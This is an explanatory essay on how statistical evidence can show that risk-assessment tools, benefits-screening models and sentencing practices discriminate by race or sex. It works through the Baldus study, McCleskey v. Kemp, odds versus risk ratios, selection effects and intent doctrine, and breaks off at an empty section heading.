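# What statistical evidence should establish that an AI decision aid discriminates

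## What a finding of discrimination has to establish

Courts, prisons and public agencies use software that scores people or recommends how an official should treat them. Such software is called a decision aid because the official, such as a judge or a benefits investigator, still makes the decision. Some of the people affected say that a decision aid discriminates against them by race, sex or national origin. They can seldom point to a remark or a motive, so they rely on statistics about many people. How much weight those statistics should carry is partly a legal question and partly a statistical one, and it is older than the software. Researchers have compared criminal sentences by race for half a century, and courts and legislatures in the United States, Canada and Europe have drawn different conclusions from the comparisons.

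### The tools

Since at least the 1930s, American officials have tried to assess the risk that a defendant or prisoner will offend again, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*. At first they relied on the judgment of a psychologist or probation officer. Modern tools replace most of that judgment with a statistical model. The developer takes records of past defendants, including facts such as age and earlier arrests, and notes whether police arrested each person again within a set time, often two years. The model weights each fact by how well it predicted a new arrest. Officials apply these weights to a new defendant's record to get a score, which the tool usually converts into a label such as low, moderate or high risk. The labels can mislead. In the tool that US federal courts use before trial, fewer than 20 percent of people in the highest of five risk levels face a new criminal charge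 while on release.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a leading tool for bail decisions, estimates the chances that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as using it statewide, along with many counties, including some added in 2026 in California, North Carolina and South Dakota. Officials present the PSA as advice. When Thurston County, Washington, adopted it, the county announced that judicial officers would still make every decision about detention and release.

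In *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*, Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) name two other widely used instruments for later stages: the LSI-R, which mostly guides treatment programmes, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the chance of reoffending and can influence a sentence. They report that agencies generally describe such scores as advisory, but that the scores often affect the outcome.

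Louisiana uses risk scores for more than advice in parole decisions. Under a law in force since August 2024, prisoners whom the state's TIGER score rates as a moderate or high risk cannot appear before the parole board. ProPublica reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have such ratings, though not all of them would otherwise be eligible for parole. The board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office and 714 in his first two years. ProPublica attributes the drop to his parole changes as a whole. No other state automatically bars prisoners from parole hearings because of their scores. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) write in *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the governor has largely ceded the board's power to an algorithm.

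Benefits agencies use software to choose whom to investigate. A model ranks claims by estimated risk of fraud or error, and staff check the claims near the top. France's family-benefits fund has picked households for checks this way since the early 2010s, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. A flag does not stop the payment by itself, but it exposes the claimant to an investigation that other claimants don't face.

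Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System*, which the Center for Justice Innovation updated in November 2026, lists summarising court documents among current uses. Warren and colleagues describe courts and prosecutors using or trying out tools that suggest charges or propose a range of sentences, and note that professional guidelines from 2025 let judges use AI to draft routine orders. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* reports that a US appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case after his careless use of AI had left his orders full of "falsehoods and fabrications". These systems are harder to audit than a risk score because they produce text. If a model's summaries left out mitigating facts more often for one group of defendants, court databases would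 not record the omissions.

### Three questions inside one claim

A claim that a decision aid discriminates raises three separate questions: what the claimant must prove, what kind of evidence may prove it, and how strong the evidence must be. Lawyers and statisticians often fail to distinguish them.

Legal systems choose whether a claimant must prove discriminatory intent or discriminatory effect. Discriminatory intent means acting because of a protected trait such as race, and merely knowing that a group will suffer is not enough. For example, an agency acts with intent if it buys a tool in order to detain more Black defendants, but not if it buys the tool for its accuracy and foresees that more of them will be detained. Software makes intent easy to hide because a permitted input that carries information about race, such as a postcode, can serve as a proxy for it.

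The alternative is to ask about effects. European law calls a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group more than others indirect discrimination, and US law has a similar idea called disparate impact. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) sets out the European Court of Human Rights' version. The claimant need not show intent, and the practice is lawful only if it has an "objective and reasonable" justification, meaning that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection reaches only intentional discrimination, so American claims about effects depend on particular statutes and regulations, which are being challenged. In September 2026 a federal judge permanently barred two federal agencies from enforcing certain disparate-impact rules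 against Louisiana entities (Dickerson, 2026, *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*). The rules were based on Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programmes with federal funding.

Evidence about a single decision can be an email or a comparison with a similarly situated person, meaning someone alike in every respect that may lawfully affect the outcome. With software, an investigator can also run a counterfactual test, which reruns the tool on the same case with only the protected trait, or a signal of it, changed. Aggregate statistics describe many decisions.

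Comparisons between individuals also need care. ProPublica describes two Louisiana prisoners with the same TIGER rating and similar criminal histories. The parole board unanimously released Alonzo Allen in 2021, while prison officials told Calvin Alexander in 2024 that he could no longer have a hearing. The outcomes differed because the law had changed in between, not because of any trait of either man.

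Aggregate figures have the opposite weakness, since they may show a clear pattern without showing whether it affected a given person. Risk scores have the same weakness. Experts told ProPublica that a tool like TIGER can predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend, but not which 40. A state that relies on the score is inferring something about an individual from a group, so it is at least awkward for that state to object when a prisoner does the same to show discrimination. The objection could still succeed, because predicting conduct and proving a legal wrong are different tasks, but the state would have to justify it.

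Statistics can be evidence of intent as well as effect. They are nearly always needed to show an effect on a group, and they are sometimes enough on their own to show intent. In 1886 the US Supreme Court inferred intent largely from numbers, after San Francisco had refused laundry permits to some 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to almost everyone else.

The last element is the strength of proof. A claimant makes a prima facie case by producing enough initial evidence that the other side must answer it. To win an ordinary civil case, the claimant must persuade the court that the claim is more likely true than not. American law sets a higher standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for some matters, and a still higher one for criminal guilt. Under the European burden-shifting rules that Zuiderveen Borgesius describes, the claimant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms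 a protected group, and the organisation must then justify the practice. Claimants may be unable to show even the disproportionate harm. For example, a bank customer whose online loan application fails can't see how often the same system refuses women.

Separating these questions shows that some familiar statements are ambiguous. A lawyer who says that statistics cannot prove discrimination may mean that the law requires intent, that a court needs evidence about the claimant's own case, or only that these statistics are too weak to win. Statistics too weak to win could still be strong enough to make an agency disclose its records.

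### Disparity and discrimination

A disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. Discrimination is a disparity or an act that violates a legal or moral standard. A finding of discrimination therefore has to establish the facts and identify the standard they violate.

Volunteer court-watchers in Los Angeles reported that average bail for Latino defendants was more than 15 times the average for white defendants. Hernández (2026) notes "some big caveats" to this finding in *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos*. Even a ratio that large does not establish discrimination by itself, because a few very large bail amounts can raise an average, and a simple comparison of averages does not account for the charges.

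A racial disparity can grow even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. After Kentucky adopted the PSA in 2013, the racial gap in release before trial widened. The law professor Megan Stevenson, whose study The Appeal summarises, found that this was largely because judges in mostly white rural areas raised their release rates more than judges in more diverse areas did. This pattern alone would not establish discrimination under an intent standard, but under an effects standard the state would have to explain why it let the reform's benefits fall so unevenly.

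Discrimination can also occur without a visible disparity. A clerk who raises one man's score because he is Black has discriminated, but that one change will not be noticeable in a table of ten thousand scores. Similarly, if a tool is too harsh on a group's young members and equally too lenient on its old ones, the errors cancel out in the group's average.

### A running example

Suppose that a tool scores 10,000 people, half of them from group A and half from group B, and flags some as high risk.

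| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged as high risk | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Flag rate | 40% | 20% |

The flag rates differ by 20 percentage points, and their ratio is 2, so members of group A are twice as likely to be flagged. Either measure can change while the other stays the same. Rates of 4% and 2% also have a ratio of 2 but differ by only 2 points, while rates of 90% and 70% also differ by 20 points but have a ratio of about 1.3. Advocates can pick whichever measure makes the disparity sound larger or smaller, so a careful account gives both, along with the rates themselves.

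So far the example shows only a disparity. The usual next step is to control for a variable by comparing people who are alike on it. Imagine a rural county and an urban one, loosely based on Kentucky, where judges release half of Black defendants and half of white defendants. After they start using a tool, judges release 80% of defendants of each race in the rural county and 60% in the urban one. If 80% of Black defendants appear in the urban county and 80% of white defendants in the rural one, the statewide release rate becomes 64% for Black defendants and 76% for white defendants, a 12-point gap where there was none. A researcher who controls for county compares defendants within each county and finds no gap. Both results are correct, but the absence of a gap within counties would rebut a complaint against an individual judge, while the 12-point gap is relevant to a complaint against the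 state. To control for many variables at once, researchers usually use regression, which estimates the gap that would remain if the groups did not differ on any of them.

If the data omit a lawful reason for a difference between groups, the gap that remains after controlling for other variables can look like bias. Controlling for a variable can also hide bias. Stevenson told ProPublica that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but that police arrest Black people for it more often because they patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. A researcher who controls for prior drug convictions treats them as a neutral fact about each person. This shrinks the racial gap, but may do so partly by hiding some of the unfairness the claimant is complaining of. No statistical test settles whether to control for a variable, because that depends on which reasons the law accepts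 and how the data came about.

The remaining doubt is whether the gap arose by chance. If the example had only ten people in each group, with four flagged in A and two in B, the rates would still be 40% and 20%. But if six flags were assigned at random among those 20 people, group A would receive four or more of them about 31% of the time. A gap that arises by chance so often is weak evidence of a real difference, and a chance finding is one that mistakes such a gap for a real difference. Larger groups reduce this risk, and with 5,000 people in each, chance would almost never produce a 20-point gap. But an analyst who compares enough groups on enough outcomes will find a striking gap somewhere, even in a fair system.

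A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and practically significant if the difference is large enough to care about. With a million people in each group, the difference between flag rates of 20.3% and 20.0% would clearly be statistically significant, but few people would think it justified a lawsuit.

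## How researchers measured racial disparities in sentencing

### Wolfgang and the raw comparison

The first major statistical challenge to racial discrimination in the American death penalty came in the case of William Maxwell, whom an Arkansas court sentenced to death for rape in 1962. His lawyers relied on a study by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang. According to Gross, in *David Baldus and the Legacy of McCleskey v. Kemp*, Wolfgang collected about 3,000 rape convictions from 1945 to 1965 in selected counties of eleven southern states. Courts in those counties were seven times as likely to sentence a Black man to death as a white man. They were 18 times as likely to impose death when a Black man was convicted of raping a white woman as in any other racial combination.

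These raw comparisons do not account for other differences between the cases. Of the other variables Wolfgang examined, only one was strongly related to death sentences: whether the man had committed another felony at the same time. It did not explain the racial pattern.

A federal appeals court rejected the study in 1968. Judge Harry Blackmun wrote that too few of the cases came from Maxwell's county, or even from Arkansas, that the figures did not "take every variable into account", and that they did not show discrimination by Maxwell's own jury.

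No study can record every variable, but a missing one can create a false gap only if it affects the sentence and is more common in one group. Suppose that race played no part in Wolfgang's cases and that a single unrecorded fact, such as a severe injury to the victim, produced the whole 18-fold gap. That fact would have to make a death sentence at least 18 times as likely. It would also have to be at least 18 times as common in the cases with Black defendants and white victims as in the other cases, so if 5% of the other cases had it, at least 90% of these would need it. A gap of about 10% is much easier to explain away, because a modest difference in an unrecorded fact is enough to produce it.

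### The Baldus study

Professors David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth addressed the missing-variable objection by recording far more about each case. They examined over 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s in two related studies, usually known together as the Baldus study. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery, used the study to challenge his sentence. The main results appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987).

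| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought death | Defendants sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |

A researcher who ignored the victim's race would have concluded that Georgia favoured Black defendants, because overall 7% of white defendants and only 4% of Black defendants received a death sentence. Most Black defendants were charged with killing Black people, and Georgia courts rarely imposed death for that. Judging from the percentages, only about one Black defendant in seven was charged with killing a white person.

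Baldus then accounted for 230 variables that might have explained the gaps on nonracial grounds. In a model that controlled for 39 of them, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high for defendants charged with killing white people as for those charged with killing Black people. The defendant's race mattered much less, with an odds ratio of 1.1.

An average over all cases can understate the effect of race in cases where officials have a real choice. Baldus used the 230-variable model to sort the cases into eight ranges by how serious the crime was. He testified that the effect of race disappeared in the most extreme cases, where everybody would agree on a death sentence, and appeared in the middle ones. In this midrange, where Baldus placed McCleskey's case, 34.4% of white-victim cases ended in a death sentence, compared with 14.4% of Black-victim cases.

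### Odds and probabilities

Baldus found that the *odds* of a death sentence were about four times greater for killers of white people, as Phillips and Marceau correctly report in *Whom the State Kills*. The U.S. Supreme Court described this result imprecisely when it wrote that these killers were 4.3 "times as likely" to receive a death sentence.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the midrange, a white-victim case had a 34.4% chance of a death sentence, so the odds were 34.4 / 65.6, or 0.52. For a Black-victim case they were 14.4 / 85.6, or 0.17. Dividing 0.52 by 0.17 gives an odds ratio of about 3.1. The risk ratio, which divides the probabilities instead of the odds, is 34.4 / 14.4, or about 2.4. Both ratios describe the same 20-point gap, but the phrase "times as likely" is correct only for the risk ratio.

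Researchers report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. It multiplies odds, which always gives a possible result, because multiplying probabilities can give an impossible one, such as 129% when a 30% chance is multiplied by 4.3. But the same odds ratio corresponds to different risk ratios depending on how common the outcome is.

| Chance of a death sentence, Black victim | Chance if the odds are 4.3 times as high | Risk ratio |
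|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| 14.4% | 42% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

The Court's wording was therefore nearly right for most Georgia murder cases, where death sentences were rare, but too strong for cases like McCleskey's. The midrange odds ratio of 3.1 differs from 4.3 because it comes from a different model and covers only some of the cases.

### Objections to Baldus, and the problem of small numbers

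The federal trial judge who first heard McCleskey's claim found the study worthless as evidence, partly because variables were missing. The researchers' questionnaires did not capture everything that made a crime better or worse, and in some cases the researchers did not know whether the prosecutor had offered a plea bargain or whether a witness had credibility problems. These doubts are reasonable, but such problems could explain the gap only if they were considerably more common in Black-victim cases.

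The judge also noted that the effect of race lost much of its statistical significance when the researchers added 20 more variables to the 230. The new variables may have explained part of the gap, or the data may have been too sparse for a model with so many variables. Only a few percent of some 2,000 cases ended in a death sentence, little more than a hundred in all, which is too few to estimate the effect of any one of 250 variables precisely.

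In another objection, the judge misread the R² of Baldus's largest model, which was between 0.46 and 0.48, as meaning that the model failed to predict the outcome in half of the cases. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, not the share of cases it gets right. A model that predicted "no death sentence" every time would have an R² of zero but would have been right in more than 90% of the Georgia cases.

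The higher courts did not settle these disputes. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and ruled against McCleskey because the study did not prove discriminatory intent in his own case.

Even a large study can have few cases in some of its subgroups. The U.S. Supreme Court gave limited weight to the figures for Fulton County, where McCleskey was tried, because they covered far fewer cases than the statewide ones. Phillips and Marceau later extended Baldus's data to see whom Georgia had executed. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Study Finds Staggering Race-of-Victim Disparities in Georgia Executions* reports that they counted 22 executions among 972 defendants who had killed a white victim and 2 among 1,503 who had killed a Black victim, so the execution rate was 17 times as high in the white-victim cases. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap, since killers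 of white people made up 39% of the defendants and 22 of the 24 people executed. The size of the ratio is uncertain, however, because it depends on the two executions in the Black-victim cases. If Georgia had executed two more killers of Black people, the ratio would have been about 8.5.

### When the control is itself biased

Federal judges choosing a prison term consult sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range based on the crime of conviction, the facts of the case and the criminal record. Most studies compared Black and white defendants with the same recommended range, called the presumptive sentence. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that the presumptive sentence depends on earlier decisions about charges, plea bargains and facts. The comparisons therefore miss any disparity in those decisions.

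Suppose that the police arrest two men, one Black and one white, for identical burglaries, and find a gun in each man's car. Federal law lets the prosecutor add a gun charge with a mandatory minimum sentence, which requires the judge to add at least five years to the burglary sentence. If the prosecutor leaves out the gun charge for the white man alone, the Black man serves five more years. But a study that controls for the presumptive sentence will find no racial gap, because the judge gave each man the sentence recommended for his charges.

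Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, linked records from the US Marshals, prosecutors, courts and the Sentencing Commission. This let them follow, from arrest to sentence, 36,659 Black and white male citizens whose cases reached federal prosecutors in fiscal years 2006 to 2008. They controlled for the offence recorded at arrest because that usually comes before the prosecutor makes any choice. Their main sample leaves out drug cases because the charging records did not give drug quantities.

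Black men's sentences averaged about 27 months longer than white men's, counting men who went free as zero. Controlling for the arrest offence and whether the case involved several defendants reduced the gap to 14.5 months, and adding criminal history reduced it to 9.6. Adding age, education and federal district reduced it to 6.9 months, mainly because Black arrestees were concentrated in districts that sentence everyone more harshly. (Kentucky's reform widened the statewide gap through a similar difference between places.) Rehavi and Starr's preferred estimate is that Black men received sentences about 9% longer than those of comparable white men.

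Rehavi and Starr traced most of the remaining 9% gap to prosecutors. About 7.5% of white arrestees faced a charge with a mandatory minimum, compared with an estimated 12.4% of Black arrestees with similar cases and records. The odds ratio is 1.75 and the risk ratio about 1.65. Adding these charges to the model shrank the gap by at least half. In this research, a variable "explains" a gap if the gap shrinks when researchers control for it. That does not make the gap fair, and here the explanation is itself a racial difference in how prosecutors charged similar men.

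Rehavi and Starr tested how far missing information could change their result. They did not know the criminal history of about 10% of the men, because those men never reached sentencing for a serious offence. They first assumed that all the Black men in this group had the longest records and all the white men the shortest, and then the reverse. The racial gap ranged from 5% to 11%. In cases that had arresting officers' notes, adding details from them, such as guns or child victims, made almost no difference.

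The arrest offence is an imperfect measure of what a person did. If officers record more serious offences for Black suspects than for white suspects who did the same thing, controlling for the arrest offence hides part of the disparity. If officers do the opposite, the method exaggerates it. Rehavi and Starr think the first is more likely, based on research on policing, but most of that research covers state and local police, not federal agents. They also say their data cannot distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, in which an official uses race to predict something else, such as reoffending. Either is illegal if prosecutors do it consciously.

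### The Sentencing Commission's reports

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, has published five reports on demographic differences in sentencing. The latest as of July 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2023) covers more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. After controlling for the available personal and offence characteristics, the Commission found that Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2% longer.

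The gap was much smaller among people sent to prison, who made up 94% of the total. In that group, Black men's terms were 4.7% longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 1.9% longer. Black men were 23.4% less likely than white men to receive probation. The Commission concludes that most of the difference arises when judges decide whether to imprison someone. For prison terms of up to 18 months, Black men's sentences were 6.8% longer than white men's. They were 1.3% longer for terms between 18 months and five years, and about 1% shorter for terms above that.

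The 4.7% figure compares only prisoners. Starr (2012), in *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases*, explains why such a comparison can mislead. If judges treat groups differently when deciding whom to imprison, the prisoners in each group are no longer comparable. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same mix of cases, with 80 serious and 20 minor in each group. Judges give 60 months for every serious case. For minor cases, they give Black defendants six months in prison and white defendants probation. Every difference in treatment favours the white defendants, but the average prison term is 60 months for white prisoners and about 49 for Black prisoners. Researchers call this problem selection, because an earlier decision has selected who is in the sample.

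The Commission's results for women may be a real example. Across all sentences, Hispanic women's terms were 27.8% longer than white women's. Among women sent to prison, Hispanic women's terms were 5.9% shorter. Starr recommends analysing all sentences together and counting probation as zero months, so the figures for all sentences are the better guide to the overall gap.

Selection also affects the U.S. Sentencing Commission's larger figures, because its data include only people already convicted and sentenced. The Commission's chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, said in its press release that a lack of data on decisions by police and prosecutors limited what the study could reveal about the causes.

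Rehavi and Starr found the opposite pattern, with no unexplained racial gap in whether a man went to prison but a steady gap in how long he stayed. The Commission used data about a decade newer, included drug cases, and separated Hispanic from white defendants, whereas Rehavi and Starr's main analysis counted most Hispanic men as white. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but nobody has shown which of them matters. Of these two well-known studies, only the Commission's would therefore support a claim that federal judges imprison Black defendants more readily than similar white defendants.

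### Researchers who find smaller gaps

Some researchers conclude that officials treat similar defendants much more equally than one would infer from the raw numbers. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), which RAND lists among its staff's outside publications, found that Black defendants received sentences about 19 months longer on average, and Hispanic defendants about five months longer. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines accounted for nearly 17 of the 19 months and for all five. Fourteen federal districts still showed significant differences after controls. If the researchers tested each of the 94 districts once at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce only about five such results, though some of the 14 are probably still false alarms.

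Rehavi and Starr agree that legitimate-looking variables explain most of the raw gap. The dispute is mainly about what to conclude from that. Someone who considers criminal history and the guidelines fair measures of what a person deserves will see the 17 explained months as a defence of the system. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* presents the same 17 months as evidence of disparate impact, because rules that apply to everyone added more time for Black defendants. Rehavi and Starr similarly note that the guidelines' heavy reliance on criminal history has a large disparate impact, whatever the policy reasons for it.

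In a 1981 review of death penalty research, the criminologist Gary Kleck concluded that courts outside the South had been less likely to sentence Black Americans to death than white Americans. This is compatible with Baldus's results, since the overall rate in Georgia was also lower for Black defendants. Kleck also found that death sentences were rarer when the victim was Black, and suggested that courts might place a lower value on Black victims. Later research has largely supported the finding about the victim's race. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reviewed 28 studies, and in 82% of them killers of white people were more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black people.

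### Bail and the random assignment of judges

All the studies described so far depend on the researcher having recorded the right variables and left out the wrong ones. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to rely less on that choice. They studied 595,186 bail cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Bail judges have the narrow task of releasing most defendants while limiting the risk that they miss court or commit a new crime before trial, so there is a clear standard for similar treatment. Judges should release Black and white defendants at the same rate when those defendants would behave the same way before trial.

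Nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues dealt with this by using the rota that assigns judges to hearings, which makes the choice of judge close to random. Judges in the same court and period therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more of them than others. A group's true risk is the share who would miss court or face a new arrest if everyone in the group were released. No judge releases everyone, so the researchers estimated this share by extending the trend across judges with different release rates. For example, if 26% of those released miss court or face a new arrest under a judge who frees 80% of a group, and 28% do under a judge who frees 90%, a straight line gives an estimate of 30% for a judge who frees everyone.

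Researchers can then compare the races fairly using the estimated risk for each. The figures below are for an imaginary judge, and "broke the rules" means missing court or being arrested again.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 740 | 670 |
| Released and broke the rules | 180 | 220 |
| Would break the rules if everyone were free (estimated) | 300 | 400 |

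The judge released 74% of white defendants and 67% of Black defendants, a raw gap of 7 points. Of the defendants who would break the rules, the judge released 180 of 300 white defendants (60%) and 220 of 400 Black defendants (55%). Of those who would keep them, the judge released 560 of 700 white defendants (80%) and 450 of 600 Black defendants (75%). The gap between white and Black defendants who would behave alike is therefore 5 points. The other 2 points come from the difference in risk between the groups.

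In New York, the racial gap in release rates was 6.8 percentage points after adjusting for the court and the time of the hearing. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points (62%) were a gap between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues call this part disparate impact, and say that showing it would probably be necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, to win a disparate impact lawsuit. When they also controlled for characteristics such as crime type and criminal history, the 4.2 points fell to 3.5. They regard the lower figure as biased, because judges' reliance on criminal history may be one source of the disparity.

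The method assumes that the trend continues in roughly the same way beyond the most lenient judges, although the main finding held under several ways of drawing the trend. It also needs a decision with one measurable aim. A sentence is supposed to punish, deter and prevent new crimes, and no later event shows whether a person deserved five years or six, so nobody could rerun the Baldus study this way. Even in bail cases the outcome partly reflects policing, because a released defendant in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood is more likely to face a new arrest for the same conduct. Arnold and colleagues take such differences as given and estimate only the disparity that bail judges add to them.

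## The intent standard in McCleskey v. Kemp and the individual case

McCleskey lost because he had not proved discriminatory intent, which the Supreme Court had defined in three decisions of the 1970s.

### Acting because of an effect

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., challenged a verbal skills test that they failed more often than white applicants. An appeals court ruled for them, borrowing a standard from a federal employment statute that requires employers to justify tests with such an effect. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a neutral rule does not violate the Constitution simply because it burdens one race more than another. The Court reasoned that a white applicant who failed could not claim a denial of equal protection, and that a Black applicant who failed the same test was in the same position. The justices also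 feared that an effects standard would cast doubt on many tax, welfare and licensing laws, which may burden the poor and the average Black person more than affluent white people. They left any wider use of such a standard to legislatures.

Unequal effects still count as evidence of a hidden purpose. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977), a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land on which a nonprofit developer wanted to build low-cost, racially integrated housing. Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing. The Court said that a claimant need only show that race was a "motivating factor" in a decision, not the only reason or even the main one. The government can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

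A court can look for such a motive in the history of the decision, the events that led up to it, officials' recorded statements, and any departure from the usual procedures or criteria. The land had been zoned for single-family homes since 1959, officials had followed their normal procedures, and the developer lost. The case would have looked very different if the suburb had suddenly changed the zoning when it heard of the developer's plans. Statistics are enough by themselves only when the pattern is stark. The Court's examples were the San Francisco laundry permits and an Alabama law that redrew a city's boundaries to exclude 395 of its 400 Black voters and none of its white ones.

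*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) dealt with harm that officials foresee. Massachusetts ranked veterans who passed a civil-service examination ahead of all non-veterans, whatever their scores, and over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Among people the state appointed between 1963 and 1973, 54% of the men and 1.8% of the women were veterans. A lower-court judge had argued that the harm to women was too inevitable to be meaningfully called unintended. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the legislature must have known about the harm, but ruled that knowledge was not enough. Legislators act with discriminatory purpose only if they choose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Inevitable harm supports an inference of purpose, but the law's history weighed against that inference. The preference had always covered anyone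 who had served, including women, and it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as nearly 3 million women.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought that when a neutral policy has such a lopsided and foreseeable effect, the state should have to prove that sex played no part in the choice. Only four states had a veterans' preference as sweeping as Massachusetts's. Others broke ties in favour of veterans or added points to their scores, which helped them without shutting women out. Marshall saw the decision to pass over these milder options as evidence of intent.

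One way to apply *Feeney* is to ask whether the policy would still have been wanted without its unequal effect. If half the veterans had been women, the legislators would presumably still have wanted to reward veterans, so the harm to women was not their reason. If the new boundary in Alabama had kept the Black voters in, nobody would have had a reason to draw it. Intent in this sense concerns a person's reasons, so a table of outcomes is only indirect evidence of it. The definition is also hard to apply to a juror who unconsciously finds the killing of a white person more outrageous, because such a juror responds to race but has no racial aim.

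### Statistics in the lower courts

The U.S. Supreme Court never ruled on the racial claim in Maxwell's challenge to the death penalty for rape, which was supported by Wolfgang's figures. After the Eighth Circuit rejected his challenge in *Maxwell v. Bishop* (1968), the Court agreed to consider only whether a jury could decide guilt and punishment in a single proceeding and whether it could choose death without any standards to guide it. In 1970 the Court sent the case back on a different ground, the selection of the jury.

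Two of the justices who decided McCleskey's case had earlier commented on Maxwell's evidence. Lewis Powell wrote in a 1972 dissent that it tended to show a pronounced disproportion in death sentences for rape, and suggested that a Black defendant who could prove such treatment might have an equal protection claim. Harry Blackmun had written the appeals court's opinion against Maxwell. In 1987, Powell wrote the Supreme Court's opinion against McCleskey, and Blackmun dissented. Blackmun explained that the analysis offered for Maxwell covered 55 cases, the Arkansas part of Wolfgang's data, and took few variables into account. Baldus's data covered 2,484 cases and more than 400 variables, included the county where McCleskey was tried, and followed cases through several stages.

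The federal trial judge in McCleskey's case had other objections besides the missing variables and the misreading of R². He questioned Baldus's assumption that jurors and prosecutors had known everything in his files. He also objected that race was closely correlated with many of the nonracial variables. This is a real difficulty, since a regression can't easily separate two facts that nearly always occur together, but it usually makes an estimate less precise rather than pushing it in one direction.

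The state's expert offered a rival explanation. He argued that if Georgia officials were sparing killers of Black people, the crimes in Black-victim cases that ended in life sentences should be worse on average than those in white-victim cases that did. He found that the white-victim crimes were worse. The trial judge thought his explanation plausible enough to contradict any initial case McCleskey had made. But the expert's finding is compatible with severe discrimination, as a hypothetical example shows.

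| | White-victim cases | Black-victim cases |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 80 | 30 |
| Minor cases | 20 | 70 |
| Serious cases ending in death | 48 (60%) | 9 (30%) |
| Serious cases ending in life | 32 | 21 |
| Minor cases ending in life | 20 | 70 |
| Share of life sentences that were for serious cases | 62% | 23% |

Here officials are twice as likely to seek and impose death for a serious crime if the victim is white. The white-victim cases that end in life sentences still involve worse crimes on average, because a larger share of white-victim crimes were serious to begin with. The right test is to compare cases of equal seriousness. McCleskey's experts did this, unlike the state's expert, and the racial gap remained.

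The appeals court assumed that the study was valid but still rejected the claim. It reasoned that juries required by law to use discretion should be expected to reach different results in cases that look alike. The court thought that the statistical evidence "confirms rather than condemns the system", since the reasons for most sentences were well documented and race seemed to matter only at the margin.

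### Why juries and employers are different

The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Powell, writing for the majority, accepted the statistics but not the conclusion that race had affected any sentence. He wrote that even a sophisticated regression can show only a risk that race entered into some decisions, and a smaller risk that it entered into any particular one. McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, but he relied on the study alone. His own expert had testified that the models describe an average effect and cannot determine whether race affected the outcome of a single case.

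The Court had, however, accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in two settings. One was the selection of jury lists. Suppose that half of a county's 20,000 eligible residents are Black, and that jury commissioners summon 100 people, of whom 25 are Black. A random draw would include so few Black people less than once in a million tries. Eligibility depends on a few facts, such as citizenship and literacy, so a court can check whether any of them explains the shortfall. The commissioners must then explain whatever shortfall remains. The Court had found violations where a group's share of the population was two or three times its share of the people summoned, and once where the ratio was only 1.6.

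The other setting was employment, where the Court had accepted regression in 1986 as evidence that an employer violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An employer is a single organisation, and it can judge everyone who applies for a job by the same qualifications.

Powell gave several reasons for refusing to extend this treatment to death sentences.

### Powell's premises and the dissenters' replies

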